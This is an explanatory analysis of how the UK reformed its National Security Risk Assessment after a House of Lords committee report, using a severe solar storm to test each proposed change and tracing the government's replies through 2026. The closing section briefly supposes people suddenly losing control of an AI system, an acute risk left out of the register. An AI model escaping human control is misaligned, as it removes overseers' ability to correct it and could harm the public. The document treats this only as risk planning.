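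## The proposed reforms and what the government did

The House of Lords committee wanted to keep the NSRA and leave the Civil Contingencies Secretariat in charge of it. But one witness, Lord Harris of Haringey, had pointed out that the national register, unlike a normal risk register, did not list the precautions in place beside each risk. The committee therefore proposed a "National Security Risk and Resilience Assessment" that would link risks to emergency plans, simulations and possible precautions, and recommended nine changes to achieve this.

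### A solar storm under the new method

A severe solar storm is a useful test of the nine changes because it is rare, nobody can predict when it will happen, and it could disrupt several networks at once. Baroness Anderson told Parliament in a written answer, *Solar Events* (2025), that officials added the risk to the register in light of the 2010 eruptions in Iceland. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, describes the current scenario in *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026). It involves one to two weeks of extreme solar activity, including at least one event about as large as the Carrington Event. This could disrupt air travel for several weeks and cut power to some areas for up to a day, or for months if the storm damaged transformers.

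The first change was to organise the assessment around consequences that many risks share. A solar storm, a gale and a cyber attack can all cut off electricity, so planners would prepare for the loss of power whatever the cause. Sir David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman described this in written evidence as working "bottom up".

But the cause can matter too. Forecasters can predict a gale further ahead than a solar storm and identify the regions it will probably hit. They may see a solar storm coming up to four days before it arrives, but they can estimate its strength accurately only about half an hour ahead. The National Audit Office therefore warned that a plan for gales may not suit a solar storm. The committee had allowed for such cases by proposing a second, smaller list of risks that were exceptionally severe or needed specialised plans.

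It also wanted officials to group risks by the type of management they need, using a system devised by Ortwin Renn, scientific director of a German sustainability institute. Renn assessed risks on nine indicators, including how long the damage would last and whether anyone could reverse it, and reduced these to six classes named after Greek myths:

| Class | Type of risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
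| Sword of Damocles | High impact, low probability | Nuclear energy |
| Cyclops | High impact, uncertain likelihood | Floods and earthquakes |
| Pythia | Highly uncertain impact and likelihood | Human interventions in ecosystems |
| Pandora's box | Uncertain impact and likelihood, with irreversible, lasting and widespread damage | Organic pollutants |
| Cassandra | High, fairly well-known impact and likelihood, but delayed damage | Climate change |
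| Medusa | Low probability and damage, but a large gap between public and expert views | Electromagnetic fields |

In Renn's classification, a solar storm looks most like a Cyclops, although scientists are so unsure of its effects on digital systems that it could also be a Pythia. As a Cyclops, it would be grouped with floods and earthquakes. All three may justify more research into their likelihood, but they need very different emergency responses. Renn's classes would therefore be more useful for deciding how to handle uncertainty than for planning a response. The committee had criticised the existing thematic groups for the same problem of combining risks that need different responses. Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use variations of Renn's classes.

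The third change was a second matrix, which would plot impact against vulnerability. The committee did not define vulnerability, and its witnesses had suggested two different measures. Kristen MacAskill proposed comparing the possible impact with how well a system can respond. Hall and his colleagues wanted to find the points in infrastructure networks where a failure would cause the most disruption.

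On either measure, a single score for a solar storm would hide large differences between sectors. National Grid has required new transformers to be highly resilient to solar storms since 2003, and the electricity industry rehearsed a joint plan with the government in 2025. In telecommunications, officials have worked out what greater resilience would cost but have not found a viable way to fund it. A vulnerability score could also lead to double counting, because better transformers already reduce the expected impact. MacAskill's version avoids some of this double counting by measuring the ability to respond.

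The next two changes would add scenarios alongside the single worst case. Existing estimates of the economic cost assume that satellite navigation fails completely. In a real storm, the signals would sometimes disappear and sometimes be unreliable. A company with a backup for lost signals might not notice unreliable ones, so unreliable signals should probably have their own scenario.

The committee wanted officials to base cascade scenarios on models of connected infrastructure. Such a scenario would trace the effects of a power cut on trains, cash machines and mobile phones. It should also include the people responsible for the response. In a July 2024 exercise, officials discovered that departments had not considered how a storm might affect their own ability to staff an emergency operation. Nobody had arranged to notify local resilience forums either.

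Under the sixth change, officials would assess the storm over five years and review that assessment annually. They would also assess it over fifteen years, because the storm is unlikely and its timing is unpredictable. The one-in-200-year estimate that Lord Arbuthnot criticised gives a likelihood of 1.0 per cent over two years, 2.5 per cent over five and 7.2 per cent over fifteen. The fifteen-year period suits decisions that take years to carry out. For example, planning for Vigil, a European satellite that should improve storm warnings, began in the early to mid-2010s, and the satellite is due to launch in 2031.

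In 2025 the government put the five-year likelihood of severe space weather at 5 to 25 per cent, which implies at least one such storm a century on average. Officials have therefore either abandoned the one-in-200-year estimate or included milder storms in the new figure.

The last proposed changes concerned information. The government would publish the Official-Sensitive NSRA except where this created a direct national security risk. For a solar storm, it could probably release almost everything except the locations of the weakest equipment. When officials first assessed a risk, they would also identify the data needed in an emergency. Vallance had told the committee about the "enormous difficulty" of getting data at the start of the pandemic. For a solar storm, such a list would have drawn attention to the nine satellites on which the Met Office mostly relies. None is British, and five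 had outlived their designed lifetimes by February 2026, although satellites often last much longer than planned.

Finally, a web portal would let users move between related risks and see the underlying data. A hospital manager could start with the solar storm, follow a link to power cuts and find out how long the hospital might need its generators.

### A shorter assessment and an independent office

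The committee also wanted a shorter NSRA, but most of its proposals would lengthen it by adding scenarios, a second matrix, fifteen-year assessments and lists of data. Annual reviews would double the routine work, from about 65 risks a year to 130. A portal would make a long document easier to use, but somebody would still have to write and check everything in it.

The two aims are compatible if the short document summarises common consequences and the rest is a database that specialists consult as needed. Even then, only the part most people read becomes shorter. The public register has grown by 83 pages since 2020, partly because officials stopped grouping most of the risks. According to HM Government, its 38 headings have become 95 entries. The average length per entry has fallen from about 3.7 pages to 2.3, so greater openness accounts for much of the extra length.

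Separately, the committee proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, led by a Government Chief Risk Officer. It would set standards, audit the country's preparations, commission research and keep a digital library of lessons from exercises and emergencies. An expert council would provide independent challenge. The office would have checked preparations independently, from outside any department, but the secretariat inside government would still have scored the risks and produced the NSRA.

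The government's preparation for solar storms shows why an outside auditor might help. In 2023 the energy department, which then coordinated work on the risk, requested summaries of the response plans for 14 sectors and received six. A year later it asked for the plans themselves and again got few replies. Officials blamed competing priorities and a lack of resources, among other things. An audit could at least have made it public that plans were missing, although it would not have provided the staff to write them.

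### The reply of March 2022

The government replied on 17 March 2022. In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers agreed with the principle of the new assessment and accepted many of its parts. Their answers to the nine changes varied considerably:

| Proposed change | Government's reply |
|---|---|
| Common consequences | The existing planning assumptions already took this approach |
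| Renn's classes | Officials would give them "due consideration" after completing the next NSRA |
| Impact-vulnerability matrix | Officials would consider a greater focus on vulnerability, with no commitment to a second matrix |
| Several scenarios | Agreed, where they would reduce uncertainty and involve different impacts and responses |
| Cascade scenarios | Officials would run exercises on linked risks after producing the NSRA |
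| Five-year window, annual reviews and fifteen-year assessments | Up to five years for suitable risks, with continuous updates, but no answer on fifteen-year assessments |
| Presumption of publication | Agreed in principle to share as much as possible |
| Data identified in advance | The new National Situation Centre had organised its data around the NSRA's risks |
| Web portal | The centre's work would support a data-driven NSRA, and officials hoped to do the same for the register |

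The planning assumptions in the first reply are the National Resilience Planning Assumptions. Officials produce them by working out the greatest plausible scale and duration of each common consequence across all the risks in the NSRA. Planners use them as a benchmark for general capabilities, such as caring for casualties.

The government was right that it already had such a system, but the committee had described the same assumptions in its report. The committee wanted the NSRA itself arranged by consequence, whereas the assumptions come from a list arranged by risk. The assumptions also do not guarantee that a general plan will work. Of the six replies about solar storms in 2023, only the one for aviation described any specific planning. The National Audit Office found no evidence that departments relying on general plans had checked whether those plans would suit a solar storm.

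The committee wanted the government to publish information unless there was a security reason to withhold it. Ministers promised only to communicate risks to "all those who need it for awareness or action", which leaves officials to decide who needs to know. On cascading risks, exercises held after the NSRA was finished could improve plans but could not change that edition's scores.

Ministers agreed with the aim of the proposed office but postponed a decision until after the Covid-19 inquiry and a review of how the government handles crises. They feared that a new body might weaken the accountability of the departments responsible for each risk. They did accept an annual parliamentary debate on the NSRA.

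The government rejected only two of the committee's recommendations, and neither concerned the NSRA's method. One would have required operators of critical infrastructure to publish audited plans for keeping their services running. Ministers thought that existing arrangements were sufficient and that publication could create security risks. The other would have paid volunteers for work they missed while helping in an emergency.

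### Who changed the method

Many of these ideas had other supporters. In January 2021, eleven months before the Lords reported, the secretariat commissioned engineers to review the 2019 method. *Building resilience*, the Royal Academy of Engineering's report on the lessons from that review, recommended using a range of scenarios, paying more attention to links between risks and putting less emphasis on likelihood. It also recommended that officials review each risk according to how sensitive it was to change, rather than at a standard interval. It found that people from different organisations could map many links together in workshops, without complex models. This gives some support to the government's choice of exercises, though it would be better to hold them before scoring the risks.

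The government adopted many of the Academy's recommendations in the 2021/22 assessment. The committee probably had some influence too, since it had privately advised two successive ministers on changes to the NSRA, and the Cabinet Office said it had worked closely with the members. The government credited both the committee and the Academy for its promise to consider vulnerability, which is the clearest case of shared influence. For the use of several scenarios and the longer window, it cited its own wider review, so the extent of the committee's influence on those changes is unknown.

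Officials completed the new NSRA in 2022 and based the 2023 public register on it. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* gives a five-year window for accidents and natural hazards but keeps two years for attacks, because the government considered estimates for attacks too uncertain beyond that. Officials also gave each score a confidence rating and drew lines from the points on the matrix to show the uncertainty. This partly answered the complaint that a single point made the scores look too exact. They still averaged the positions of some sensitive risks but plotted most of the others separately.

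The method allowed officials to add scenarios where the impacts or the planning would be substantially different. They have done so sparingly. The 2026 register has 87 standalone risks and only eight linked scenarios. Its separate entries for coastal, river and surface-water flooding are useful, but they cover different kinds of flood rather than different severities of the same kind.

Baroness Hallett's first report from the Covid-19 inquiry, in July 2024, repeated the criticism of single worst-case scenarios. She also called for the government to assess long-term risks and how different risks could combine, and recommended an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness. The government's response in January 2025 included plans for a national pandemic exercise, which took place later that year as Exercise Pegasus. Also in January, the government published the *National Risk Register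 2025*, the first edition to draw on a continuously updated NSRA.

By July 2026 the government had still not adopted multiple scenarios. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office's progress report on the government's 2025 plan, again described one reasonable worst case for each risk. Officials were reviewing the method to "consider multiple risk-scenarios", and any changes would start in 2027. The government had agreed to use several scenarios in March 2022, so the main reform, if it happens, will have taken at least five years.

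The pandemic scenario has changed more. It now covers an unknown "disease X", and the Cabinet Office said that planning included all five routes by which diseases spread. But officials still use one main figure for how many people will fall ill. They assume, as they did for influenza, that up to half the population will have symptoms, though they acknowledge that the true share could be higher or lower.

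### What the 2026 register kept and changed

Officials may also have corrected the impact score. HM Government now describes it as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the seven dimensions. If the highest scores determine the result, Beddington's objection to averaging no longer applies, but the published description does not include a formula.

The register also covers cascades in more detail. It describes how a national power cut could stop water, communications and transport, drawing on the major 2025 power outages in Spain and Portugal. After further analysis of the effects on essential services, officials raised the impact score for the loss of drinking water to the highest level. These changes improve individual entries, but the government has not published the set of cascade scenarios that the committee wanted.

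According to Defence Online (2026), officials added seven risks in July 2026 and removed disruption to Russian gas supplies because the UK had become less dependent on them. The removal suggests that the list does not have to keep growing. Some of the additions followed real events, such as the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. In 2020, Hargreaves had admitted this tendency to look backwards, and more frequent updates will not fix it.

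The government moved closer to the committee's position on publication than its 2022 reply had suggested. In the foreword to the 2023 register, the government said it had withheld information only for specific reasons, such as national security or commercial confidentiality. The 2026 edition follows a "transparent by default" policy. However, the exception for commercial information is broader than any the committee proposed, and the NSRA itself remains classified.

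The government has not published a separate matrix for vulnerability, but officials now make an assessment close to the one MacAskill suggested. In 2026 they tested 23 national response capabilities against the planning assumptions, with a dedicated team to challenge the results. Because this assessment is internal, outsiders cannot see which capabilities fell short. The government also plans panels of outside experts to examine preparations for the most severe crises, and held a trial in December 2025. These panels will do part of the proposed office's work, but they will be less independent than a separate body with its own staff because the Cabinet Office will convene them.

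The government took longer to act on chronic risks. In 2022 it promised to assess them separately within the NSRA, then removed them from it altogether. It did not publish a replacement until 8 July 2025. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 medium- and long-term risks. Departments must now show how these risks could worsen the sudden events in the NSRA, which addresses much of Lord Triesman's concern about the gap between the two. The government has still not published a fifteen-year assessment of rare sudden events, and has extended the original assessment window for a solar storm by only three years.

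### Where artificial intelligence fits

Artificial intelligence is hard to place in this division. In 2023 the Cabinet Office discussed it among the chronic risks but said that its effects spanned both kinds. By 2025 the government had classified it as chronic, as the security minister Dan Jarvis confirmed in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 2026 guide also classifies AI as chronic but requires departments to consider how it affects sudden events.

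Treating AI as a chronic risk works reasonably well for cyber attacks. AI can make attacks faster and easier to launch, but officials already assess them over two years and update their scores continuously. The chronic label does little harm if officials promptly include AI's effects in those updates.

It works less well for an accident caused by AI itself. People could lose control of an AI system suddenly and need an emergency response, which fits the government's description of an acute risk. When an MP asked whether the next register would include such scenarios, Jarvis replied that the technology department's separate AI risk register already included them. None of the new entries in July 2026 covered one. The NSRA's continuous updates could keep pace with this fast-changing risk, but only if officials added an entry for it.
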